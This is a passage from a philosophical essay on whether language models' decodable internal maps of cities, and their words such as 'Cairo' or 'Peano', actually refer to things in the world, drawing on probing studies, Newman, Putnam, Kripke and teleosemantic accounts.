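Measuring this alignment requires knowing which colour each word names, so it shows that the correct match fits, not that a learner could find it unaided. If colours were evenly spaced around a wheel, one could rotate the wheel so that "red" sat where "green" should be and the fit would be just as good, as with the circle of months. Real colours are less regular. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If people's use of colour words reflects such differences, a learner would need fewer labelled pairs.

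Cities are more promising than months or colours because their arrangement is so irregular. Three labelled places are enough to align a flat map that has the right proportions but no compass or scale. Two of them fix its position, size and rotation, and a third that isn't in line with them shows whether the map is a mirror image. Feuerstein and colleagues could rank places fairly well with a handful of labels, so the large number of labels in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment is due more to the probing method than to information missing from text.

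The matching might even be possible without any labels. Suppose the octopus surfaced with a decoded map of the world's cities and was given a photograph of the Earth at night. If he knew that the names on his map belonged to the lights, he could look for the assignment of names to lights that fits best, as Schnaus and colleagues did with animals and aeroplanes. With a map as good as a probe's, he would probably get the continents right, but individual cities would be much harder. Even with labels, Barenholtz's probe on Llama-2-7B typically missed by more than the distance from Paris to Milan. A better map might let him name every light correctly, but that would not settle whether his words had referred to those cities while he was underwater.

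## Does an accurate internal map refer to the places on it?

Suppose that a language model has an accurate map of the world's cities and uses it whenever it writes about them. No experiment has shown this for places, but assuming it lets us ask what the map is about separately from whether it is accurate. Even if the octopus arranged his names exactly as the cities are arranged on Earth, a defender of the reference claim would still say that his words are not connected to any city.

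### The mirror-image probe

Latitudes north of the equator are positive only by convention, so a researcher could fit a probe with south as positive instead. In the ridge formula, this means replacing the table of labels Y with YR, where

R = [ −1 0 ; 0 1 ]

changes the sign of every latitude and leaves every longitude alone. On ordinary axes, the new labels draw a mirror image of the world, with New Zealand near the top and east still on the right. The weights become

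W′ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀYR = WR

because Y comes last in the formula. The new predictions, AWR, are the old ones with the sign of each latitude changed. The total squared error is

‖YR − AWR‖² = ‖(Y − AW)R‖² = ‖Y − AW‖²

because changing the sign of an error doesn't change its square. The same is true for the places in the test set and for their distances from the average, so R² is unchanged. The penalty on large weights is unchanged too, so cross-validation picks the same λ.

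The toy probe from earlier illustrates this. Porto Alegre, Kampala and Oslo had activations of −1, 0 and 2, and with λ = 1 the weight was 25. If their latitudes are mirrored from −30, 0 and 60 to 30, 0 and −60, the weight becomes −150/6 = −25. The probe then predicts −25 for New Orleans, whose mirrored latitude is −30, so it misses by 5 degrees, as before.

The activations therefore fit the mirrored world as well as the real one, and the researcher's labels determine which one the probe's map shows. Interventions can't distinguish them either, because pushing "Cairo" north with the first probe makes the same change to the activations as pushing it towards negative latitudes with the second. One could check which way the activations move when a text describes a place as "further north", but this only links a direction inside the model to another word.

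The mirrored labels show only that a high R² can't be what ties Llama-2's activations to one layout rather than its reflection. The activations could still be about places, just as a printed map of Norway is still a map of Norway when it is upside down.

Something else has to supply the orientation. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) illustrates this with maps made from newspapers. Recchia and Louwerse fixed 49 American cities at their true coordinates and used word statistics to place the fiftieth, repeating this for each city. Fixing the cities barely raised the best correlation with the true positions, from 0.66 to 0.68, but it made the results more stable. When they changed the minimum length of the articles, the correlation stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 with fixed cities, but ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 without them. They compare this to someone who reads about Hayward,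 California, and already knows where San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley are. When a researcher uses a probe on a language model, the known locations come from the researcher's file instead of from the model.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. He pointed out that any collection of enough things has every such pattern, because one can always define relations that produce it.

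Suppose someone claims that three pebbles have the same structure as Oslo, Cairo and Durban, ordered from north to south. We can name the pebbles after the cities and call one pebble "above" another if its city is further north. The claim is now true, but we have learned only that there are three pebbles. Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman.

If Gurnee and Tegmark had claimed only that some relation or other among Llama-2's activations has the structure of the world's geography, their claim would be equally true of 39,585 grains of sand. Williams (2025) raises this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, where he warns that structural correspondences are everywhere. If they were enough for representation, any structure would represent countless things.

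### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam raised a related problem for words in *Models and Reality* (1980). Using a theorem from mathematical logic, he argued that even an ideal theory, one that fits every possible observation, can be true under unintended interpretations. A year later he published a simpler version of the argument that swaps the things words refer to.

If "Oslo" referred to Auckland and "Auckland" referred to Oslo, the sentence "Oslo is north of Auckland" would seem to be false. But we could keep it true by also reinterpreting "is north of", so that it applies to two cities exactly when the ordinary phrase would apply after swapping Oslo and Auckland. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Adding more sentences doesn't rule out this reinterpretation, because the swap applies to them too.

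In the earlier example, the distances of 3, 4 and 5 kilometres between the three towns could fix which name belongs to which dot only because the reader already knew what "kilometres from" meant. Putnam's argument does not assume this knowledge, and without it no arrangement is irregular enough to match the names to the dots.

Someone might add that "Oslo" refers to whichever city caused people to use the name. Putnam replied that this only adds to the theory, and that we could reinterpret "caused" along with everything else. David Lewis and other critics thought he had missed the point. If a causal theory of reference is correct, the causal connection itself fixes what "Oslo" refers to, whether or not anybody describes it. Lewis also thought that some relations are more natural than others, which makes being north of something a better candidate for the meaning of "north" than Putnam's contrived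 substitute.

Putnam's argument also applies to people, so it can't show that language models are worse off than we are. He was attacking the view that truth is independent of anything people could find out, not concluding that nobody has ever referred to Oslo. If Lewis was right about how people's words avoid the problem, a language model's words might avoid it in the same way, but only if they have the right connection to Oslo, and having more true sentences about Oslo would not be enough for that.

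### What random labels rule out

Newman's objection relies on the freedom to choose a relation after seeing which things it has to connect. A researcher who fits a linear probe gives up most of this freedom, because the probe has to be a weighted sum of the activations and has to work for places left out of the fitting.

Suppose the researcher shuffles the coordinates, so that Oslo gets Lima's and Lima gets Nairobi's. The probe will fail on new places, because the activations for "Helsinki" contain nothing about which coordinates Helsinki got in the shuffle. With the 5,984 test places in Barenholtz's comparison, the correlation between predicted and shuffled latitudes would usually be within 0.03 of zero. For the real latitudes, his R² of 0.89 with Llama-2-7B implies a correlation of at least 0.94.

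Shuffling individual places is a weak control for most purposes, but it is the right one for Newman's objection, because his pebbles fit every set of labels equally well. The places might not have been decodable from Llama-2, so the fact that they are establishes more than Newman's empty kind of structure. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) reports that larger and better language models arrange words more as human brain responses do, and holds that Newman's objection doesn't apply to that match either.

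The reply works less well against Putnam. It rules out random swaps of cities, but not orderly ones such as the mirror image. It also doesn't rule out other quantities that vary smoothly with location. Average temperature, for example, generally falls from the equator to the poles, so a probe for temperature would probably score well too, and its score alone wouldn't show whether the activations are about climate or position.

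The internal map that matches the places isn't unique either. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks of the type used in language models on geometry problems about real cities. Networks trained on distance problems arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, while those trained on angle problems arranged them in something like a sheet. Yet linear probes could read coordinates from most of these networks. Park warns that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

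Even a unique match would still be a correlation. A botanist can estimate past rainfall from the width of a tree's rings, but few people would say that the rings refer to the rain.

### A map of Middle-earth

If decodability were enough for reference to real places, only real places should be decodable. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) tested this in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, using J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The number of times city names occurred together predicted the cities' longitudes and latitudes in Middle-earth. Louwerse and Zwaan had used a similar method to map the United States from millions of words of newspaper text, but this study used a few novels about places that have never existed.

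Louwerse and Benesh also asked people to estimate where the cities were. Some had read Tolkien's texts and others had memorized a map, and the two groups gave very similar estimates. The word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's. People can therefore also build a map of a fictional place from text, so a language model that has such a map isn't showing a defect unique to machines.

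In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) investigated which feature of the text makes such maps possible. They invented maps of 20 cities, called A to T, and generated 10,000 short statements about each map, such as "A north_of B". In some collections every pair of cities appeared equally often, and in others nearby pairs appeared more often. They made word vectors with several methods and laid the cities out by the similarity of their vectors. Because this procedure can rotate, stretch or flip a map, they aligned each result with the true map before scoring it.

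GloVe, a standard method, produced maps whose correlation with the true map was between 0.88 and 1.00 when nearby cities appeared together more often. The correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.77 when all pairs appeared equally often, although the statements still gave the direction from each city to every other. So GloVe's maps depended mostly on how often cities appeared together, and little on the content of the statements. Avery and colleagues recovered the maps from equally frequent statements with a different model, which stores each statement and compares the contexts when it needs them.

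A reader who understands "A is north of B" learns a claim that could be false, whereas a method that counts names can put A and B in the right places without using that claim. A large language model may do either or both, and we can't tell which from its R².

The implications of the Middle-earth example depend partly on what fictional names refer to. Many philosophers think that "Rivendell" refers to nothing. Others think it refers to an abstract object that Tolkien created, roughly as a composer creates a symphony. On either view, "Rivendell" doesn't refer to a place on Earth, so decodable coordinates are not enough for a name to refer to one.

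A chance match with real places would not make a model's activations refer to them. If explorers found an archipelago whose islands were arranged exactly like Tolkien's cities, a model trained on his books would have an accurate map of it, but it would be strange to say that the model's activations had been about those islands all along. Tolkien's decisions explain how the activations are arranged, and the islands did not influence them. The layout of the real world, however, does help to explain why Llama-2's activations are arranged as they are.

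### One text from two worlds

Park's experiment can sharpen this argument. The training text had seven kinds of problem about 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes. One line gave the distance between two cities as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The text never gave the cities' coordinates. After the network was trained on all seven kinds, its activations varied mainly along directions that formed a recognizable map of the world, visible without a probe.

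Now suppose the coordinates had come from an invented planet with 5,075 cities in the same positions. The training text would have been identical, and the same training run would have produced the same network. A code that might stand for Oslo when the coordinates come from the real planet would stand for no real city when they come from the invented one. Since the activations would be the same in both cases, whatever makes a code stand for Oslo must lie outside the network.

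One could consistently reply that the network represents the same arrangement of 5,075 points in both cases. But this concedes Bender and Koller's claim about reference, because representing an arrangement that two planets can share is not the same as referring to a particular city in Norway.

Park also added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the network further on problems about them. Training on angles improved the network at the other kinds of problem about Atlantis too, while training on distances improved it only at distances. The fact that the cities were invented could not affect how well the network absorbed them, because Park generated the text about Atlantis in the same way as the text about everywhere else.

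### Can structure give content?

Structure may still matter to reference. Anders Søgaard gives it the central role in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) and argues that a learner can probably work out what words refer to from raw text alone. He reasons that concepts occur together in fairly stable patterns across languages, and between language and other sources such as images, because all of them reflect the same world.

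For latitude, Søgaard's argument would require the decoded map to be distinctive enough to be matched to the right cities without labelled pairs. Schnaus and colleagues' experiments with photographs suggest that such matching can work for small sets of things, though nobody has shown it for a language model's map of the world. A successful match would be strong evidence against the signal claim. It would refute the reference claim less clearly, because finding the thing that best fits a word doesn't show that the word already referred to it.

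Putnam imagines an ant that crawls across the sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. Anyone who knows Churchill's face could match the line to him, but the ant hasn't drawn him. The comparison is too harsh on a language model, because its map is not an accident like the ant's line. But it does show that how a likeness came about matters as well as the likeness itself.

Holger Lyre's *"Understanding AI"* (2024) combines structure with other connections to the world. It distinguishes functional, social and causal grounding and treats each as a matter of degree. Lyre considers evidence that language models develop world models a strong argument that they understand language in an elementary sense. The latitude result could then count in favour of understanding, without being decisive, if it reflects part of a working model of the world and not just a pattern that a probe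 can find. Treating grounding as a matter of degree is less help with the narrower question of whether an activation is about Cairo or about a city on another planet with the same layout.

On the philosophical accounts that Williams applies to language models, a system's internal states represent external things only if the system exploits a structural correspondence between them. A structural correspondence pairs the states with the things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The system exploits this correspondence if the correspondence helps to explain why the system succeeds at some task.

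The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains "place cells". Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In some models of how rats plan a route, the brain follows the links between these cells before the rat moves, to find the shortest way to the goal. If these models are right, the rat reaches the goal because the links match the layout of its surroundings.

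Williams divides exploitation into two requirements, one of which is that later processing must respond to the internal relation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who imagines that slight differences in the colour of a person's neurons happen to match some pattern in the environment. The colours don't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

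For latitude, the model has to respond to how the activations for two cities are related, for example by using the difference between them to work out which is further north. It isn't enough that the model's output changes when a researcher moves one city on the internal map. The closest evidence Williams discusses is about capitals. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector, and that adding the same vector to "China" gave "Beijing". Other such edits often made the right capital more likely without changing the answer, and 37% of them had no effect.

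The second requirement is that the system's success depends on its internal states matching the things they supposedly represent. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

### A map of the world or a map of the text?

Word statistics are harder to dismiss than asteroids as what a language model's map represents. They have much the same structure as the world, so a model might rely on the match between its activations and the statistics. The match with the world would then be a side effect. Even a model that uses its map all the time might be using it as a map of how people write rather than of places.

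Williams says we have to know what counts as success before we can decide between these. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the next word. He argues that a base model's task is prediction, because its training rewarded probable text whether or not it was true. Training on people's ratings can give a chatbot a different task, since the raters reward answers partly for being true.

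He proposes adjusting the arrangement of the activations in two ways, once towards the real world and once towards the word statistics, to see which adjustment helps the model more. The test needs cases where the two disagree. For example, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the actual capital.

A version for latitude could use Rome, which is slightly further north than New York. Suppose most writers assume it is further south. Researchers could move Rome in the model's activations to its true latitude, then to the latitude writers assume, and measure how well the model predicts text each time. If the true latitude improved the predictions more, the best explanation would be that the model uses the real layout to predict what people write. If the false latitude improved them more, the map would look more like a map of people's beliefs.

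The result isn't obvious in advance. Williams points out that a base model could keep a record of the facts and adjust its answer when the text seems to come from someone who is bad at geography. That might be an efficient way to predict text by many writers who are each wrong about different things.

Chen and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they edited GPT-Neo, but Williams finds two gaps in their work. They scored GPT-Neo, a base model, by whether it named the right country instead of by how probable its answers were. They also didn't compare moving cities around the globe with changing how the cities' names are associated, so their results can't show which structure the model uses.

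### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Probes provide good evidence for the first condition, even if much of the information they find is about countries and regions. Edits to the activations provide some evidence for the second, especially when the task is to state a coordinate, but that condition is assumed here anyway.

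The third condition is harder to apply because a probe's error may not be the model's error. Suppose a probe places Nauru in the Indian Ocean. If the model also writes that Nauru is a short flight from Mauritius, there is a good case that its activations misrepresent Nauru's location. If it writes that Nauru is north-east of Australia, the mistake is probably the probe's. Ernie Davis's proposed test, which asks a model how far apart two cities are when the probe has misplaced one of them, could therefore provide evidence of misrepresentation as well as use.

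Calling something an error also requires a standard of correctness. Williams notes that Harding is content to stipulate the model's task, whereas Williams looks for one that doesn't depend on how people interpret the model. If researchers stipulate that the task is geography, placing Nauru near Mauritius is a mistake, but they have then supplied the standard as well as the probe's labels. If the task is to predict text by writers who confuse the two countries, the same activations may be correct for that task.

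A model trained on Tolkien could meet all three conditions. Its activations could carry information about where Rivendell is in the books, the model could use this information to continue a story about a journey, and it could wrongly put Rivendell east of the Misty Mountains. We could reasonably say that the model represents Rivendell's position and has got it wrong, even though the valley doesn't exist. A model that meets the same conditions for Cairo would represent a latitude for Cairo. Something else, such as the history of the name or of the model's training, would still be needed for the model to be attributing that latitude to the city in Egypt.

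## Can a text-trained model's words refer through human speakers or through training?

People often refer to things they know little about. Someone who has heard only that Aristotle was a Greek philosopher knows nothing that distinguishes him from Plato, but can still ask when Aristotle was born, and the question is about Aristotle. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained why in lectures from 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. People who knew Aristotle used a name for him, others picked it up from them, and it has passed from speaker to speaker ever since. The question is about Aristotle because the speaker got the name through that chain.

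Putnam made a similar point about common nouns in 1975. Suppose someone knows only that elms and beeches are trees and can't tell them apart. If they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. Putnam attributed this partly to the word's history and partly to deference, because ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree experts call a beech.

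Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet each group referred to the liquid on its own planet. The two planets with identically arranged cities raise the same problem for a language model, and Putnam would answer it the same way. If the name "Oslo" in the training text comes from people who used it for a city in Norway, that history can determine which city the name refers to, even though nothing inside the model does.

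### The octopus and the beech

Bender and Koller argue that O's words lack reference, partly because O could not pick out a word's referent from a set of objects. But Putnam's speaker, who can't tell an elm from a beech, would fail the same test and still refers to beeches when he says "beech", so failing the test doesn't show that O's words lack reference.

Someone who confuses elms with beeches can still recognize a tree and ask a botanist, while O can't pick out anything on land and has nobody to ask. The elm example shows that people can refer to a thing without being able to distinguish it from similar things. It is less clear that someone who could recognize nothing could refer.

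Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that even this may be possible. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. His only substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, but his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have made no statement.

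Now suppose a language model learns from the text that Luke read and produces the same sentence. The usual reason for comparing the model to the ants is that it has no experience of Peano, no reliable beliefs about him and no way to recognize him. Luke has none of these either, but he differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The model's training text came from the same people, so its inputs were "forms with particular histories of referential use". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's isolation from the world is not a good reason to deny that its "Peano" refers to him, but they don't claim to have proved that it does.

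Their argument challenges the reference claim but not the signal claim. They note in a footnote that Bender and Koller mostly ask whether a system can learn how words relate to things, while their own question is only whether the system's words have that relation to things.

In a reply, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but warn against generalizing it to all of a language model's words. The chain for "Peano" starts with a man, but it is hard to say what the chain for "although" would start with.

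### Does a model have to intend to refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen believe the main question is whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They think the way chatbots talk gives some reason to say yes, and they consider two reasons to say no.

One requirement is that members of a community draw similar conclusions from a word. For example, anybody who uses "elm" should be ready to infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". But language models are best at learning connections between words, so this requirement is unlikely to exclude them.

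The other is that a speaker may have to intend to refer. This might require only an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which Luke has and the ants lack. It can't mean intending to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel, and it can't require explicit thoughts about one's linguistic community, because young children don't have them. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, but they leave open whether a language model could have the implicit intention, since intending might require consciousness, goals of one's own or something else that models may lack.

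Critics have focused on this condition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff that others use the term for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that facts outside the speaker's mind help to determine reference, but denies that this makes intentions unnecessary. One can intend to refer to water without knowing what water is made of, so reference could still depend on intentions in the Twin Earth case. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the chain is enough. It has less force against Mandelkern and Linzen, who had already allowed that a modest intention might be necessary.

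They end with Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably accept that he has referred to Peano. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reference requires sensory contact with the world. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so we may accept that he refers because we assume he has intentions, and it is in doubt whether a language model has any.

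The octopus is a harder case. Bender and Koller stipulate that he detects patterns in the signals, but he may not know that they are words or that A and B use them to talk about anything. If he doesn't, he can't intend to use "coconut" as they do. On the version of the theory that requires this intention, his "coconut" would not refer to coconuts, and finding more patterns would help only if it led him to realize that the signals were a language.

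### Reference without intentions

Some philosophers think a language model's words can refer even if the model has no intentions. A photocopier has no intentions, but the name "Cairo" on a photocopied page still refers to Cairo. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that meaningful text can be produced even by n-gram models, which are very simple language models that predict each word from the few words before it. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are not part of our linguistic communities, but that their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

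A model of this kind can produce "Cairo is in Egypt" because "Egypt" often follows "Cairo is in". It has no layers from which a probe could read a latitude. If its words refer, then a model's words can refer without a decodable map.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also thinks people look for meaning in the wrong place. He distinguishes theories of how mental states come to be about things from theories of how words do. On his view, a model might fail every test for having thoughts about Cairo and still use the word "Cairo" meaningfully, because the word's meaning depends on a language that already exists.

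Grindrod applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. In this account, producers keep a naming practice going because they know the bearer, as Peano's friends and students did. Consumers, like Luke, pick up the name and rely on the producers. Grindrod argues that language models can use names meaningfully but can't be producers, which seems right for a model that has only text. It can use "Cairo" because residents, pilots and map-makers deal with the city, but it could not introduce a name for an island that nobody had described.

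The chain also passes on the ambiguities of the text. Language models learn from many communities, and "robin" refers to one kind of bird in Britain and another in North America. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the reference of a model's words may often be indeterminate as a result, but add that the same is true of people's words to a lesser degree.

### What would make a vector about Cairo?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask both whether the words a model prints refer and whether its activations do. The word "Cairo" on a photocopy may refer to Cairo, but nothing inside the photocopier represents the city. If a language model's internal states are about Cairo, its words might get their meaning from those states as well as from the people who wrote its training text.

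They argue that of their five kinds of grounding, only referential grounding can answer this question, because the others connect one representation to another. Linking "football" to an image of a pitch doesn't explain what makes the image about pitches. Agreement between two speakers and entries in a database both presuppose words that already have content. Relations between words aren't enough either, because they can form indefinitely many coherent networks, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world.

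They illustrate the point with an imaginary brain implant that records everything people see, hear and do. A neural network trains on millions of these lifelong recordings by predicting the next few seconds of each. It would connect the word "coconut" to the look and weight of coconuts, but it would still have only recordings of other people's contact with the world. If second-hand data is a problem for a text model, it is also a problem for this one. The difference is that the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does.

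Coelho Mollo and Millière take their own answer from theories that philosophers developed for brains. In the version published in 2026, they set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, and it must have the function of carrying that information because of how it was selected.

Too many things carry causal information for that alone to count as meaning. Smoke carries information about fire, but it isn't a statement that there is a fire, and it can't be mistaken. Functions make mistakes possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that teleological theories usually take an item's function to be what it was selected for. For example, certain neurons near the back of the brain respond to edges in what a person sees, and evolution favoured them because this was useful.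 If they respond when no edge is there, they fail to perform their function and so misrepresent what is there.

A text-trained model can meet the first condition indirectly. Cairo's position affects its weather, trade and travel, which affect what people write, which affects the model's activations. This chain is long, but so is the one that connects most people to enriched uranium, which they know about only from what others say. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the form of language often reflects the world. In "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), Caesar's verbs follow the order of events. A model might learn which way time runs from clues like this, but it can't learn that from counts of words that occur together.

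### How could training give a state a function?

The second condition is harder to meet, because a base model's function is to predict text, not to be right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think tuning on human feedback can give the model a function that involves the world. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards that usually include truthfulness. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

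Suppose two sets of activations influence how a base model completes "The capital of Australia is". One reflects how often "Australia" occurs near "Sydney", and the other reflects which city is the capital. Raters prefer "Canberra", so the tuning strengthens the influence of the second set. Those activations now have their influence because they carried accurate information about Australia. If they later lead the model to answer "Melbourne", they have failed to do what the tuning selected them for, so they have misrepresented something.

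In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that a prompt could supply a temporary function. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, GPT-3 received a few colour words with their numerical codes, then had to give the codes for other colours. The examples set a standard that depends on what colours are really like. This route seems weaker, since the model's parameters don't change and nothing persists after the answer.

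In their later post on the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward case. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in formal domains such as board games. A model trained to predict legal moves does better if it keeps track of the board, so training may favour activations because they track it. The Othello experiments fit this description well, since editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves to match.

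The main argument doesn't apply to the most careful probing studies of geography, because they used base models such as Llama-2 and Pythia, which had no tuning on feedback. The tentative argument might apply if tracking latitude helped Llama-2 to predict text and training favoured the activations for that reason. But training might equally have favoured them for tracking climate, or the words that tend to appear near a city's name. A probe can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures only what the activations contain after training.

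Other philosophers are more confident. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training a language model is similar enough to evolution to satisfy theories of meaning based on selection. It also cites research on world models as evidence that activations refer to things in the world.

### The world or the raters?

The main objection to this argument is that human feedback connects a model to people's opinions, not to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that a base model's activations represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the right kind of grounding to ask about, but objects that the history of selection gets its link to the world from the raters.

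If most raters wrongly believed that Rome is south of New York, they would prefer answers that say so, even if they had been instructed to reward the truth. Tuning would then strengthen whatever activations produced those answers. The reward model adds a further step, because the language model learns to satisfy a prediction of what raters would prefer.

When raters can check an answer in an atlas, what they believe is nearly always true. Rewarding a model for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia could therefore give its activations the function of tracking either the capital or what raters believe the capital is. The same ambiguity arises in biology. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, most of which are flies, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things. If this ambiguity is enough to show that a model's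 activations aren't about the world, it may also show that the activity in a frog's brain isn't.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the objection more general. It argues that nothing guarantees that a model's states continue to represent the world, because people can freely alter the training text, the ratings and the prompts. Requiring a guarantee is too strict, because a thermometer doesn't have one either, since someone can hold a match under it. The possibility of tampering makes a source less reliable, but it doesn't show that the source never carried information.

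Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a different conclusion by treating a language model the way philosophers of science treat a scientific model. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers have constructed, and that people mostly use it to generate made-up members of that class. This is a good description of what developers are trying to build, but a system as a whole could represent appropriate texts while some of its activations also represented Cairo, because writing appropriately about Cairo may require keeping track of the city.

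In a comment under the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned model differs from a simple automatic controller, such as an oven thermostat, which people also tune and judge for success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, since they don't claim that having states with content amounts to understanding or having a mind. If an oven's sensor can represent temperature, showing that a model's activations represent latitude would establish much less than many people expect.

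### Images, feedback and tools

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that a model learns only from form, so it can't show that the words of a chatbot trained on people's ratings lack meaning. Ratings provide information from outside the text about which answers people judged better, and they are closer to Bender and Koller's marks for "entailed" than to more text. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, fine-tuning has become more central to models' abilities since 2023, alongside the spread of images and tools.

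Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model that receives pixels might learn only patterns among pixels. If a language model turns spoken commands into instructions for a separate robot, the robot's movements don't give the model any new ability to refer.

They see a more important change in systems whose training connects perception, action and success. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which train on images, language, and the robot's own positions and movements. If training favours internal states because they help a robot pick up a cup, the link to the world doesn't have to depend on a rater's opinion, since the robot fails if the cup is somewhere else, whatever anyone believes. This would answer the objection for cups, but not for the latitude of Cairo, which makes no difference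 to whether a robot picks up a cup.

Tools also make it harder to say which part of a system represents something. Suppose a chatbot searches the web for Cairo's coordinates and copies them into its answer. The system as a whole has used accurate information about Cairo, but the language model may not have had that information in its activations before the search. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content in different ways.

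### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that reference can pass from people to models through text, and describes a similar argument by Koch (2025) about names. But he thinks the image of a word hooking onto an object leaves too much out. We judge that another person is talking about Paris from how she uses the name, distinguishes the city from others, answers questions and accepts corrections, because we can't inspect the private connection between her mind and the city.

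Rhee therefore proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that people use to identify the same thing. Part of a person's profile comes from perception and memory. A language model has only the traces that such profiles leave in text, which training turns into numerical relations spread over many parameters and activations. The context then determines which parts of a profile become active.

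The chain of use may explain why a model's "Paris" refers to a city in France, but not how the model continues to write about that city over several paragraphs. A decoded latitude could help explain this, especially if changing it altered the model's answers to a range of questions about the city.

A profile can't replace the chain, because models trained on identical text from two planets would have identical profiles. Rhee doesn't dispute this, since he means to extend the historical account. He thinks research on models' internal workings gives indirect evidence for his view.

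### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether reference is the right thing to look for. They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. Somebody can know what "unicorn" means although there are no unicorns for the word to refer to. On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has meanings, because knowing that it trained only on text doesn't settle the question.

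Probing evidence matters most directly on this view. If a model's states represent Cairo as nearer to Alexandria than to Oslo, and the model uses this to judge which journey is longer, then it has some of the relations that make up the concept of Cairo. The mirror image of the map is no objection, because a conceptual role doesn't have to determine which way round the world is. But the model has to use the relations in its reasoning. Distances that only a researcher's probe can extract would not be part of the concept's role.

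Coelho Mollo and Millière think relations of this kind are enough for logical words such as "and" and "or". Inferences can distinguish the two words, though the equations between logical formulas could not. "It is raining" follows from "It is raining and cold", but not from "It is raining or cold". For words like "dog" or "Cairo", they think something must also connect the network of relations to the world.

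Twin Earth provides a similar objection. "Water" could have the same role in the reasoning of people on both planets, so its role doesn't determine which liquid they are talking about. Defenders of conceptual roles can accept this and say that the two groups share a meaning but differ in reference. This reply conflicts with Bender and Koller's definition, on which meaning always relates language to something outside it, so the two sides partly disagree about whether to call the role or the reference "meaning".

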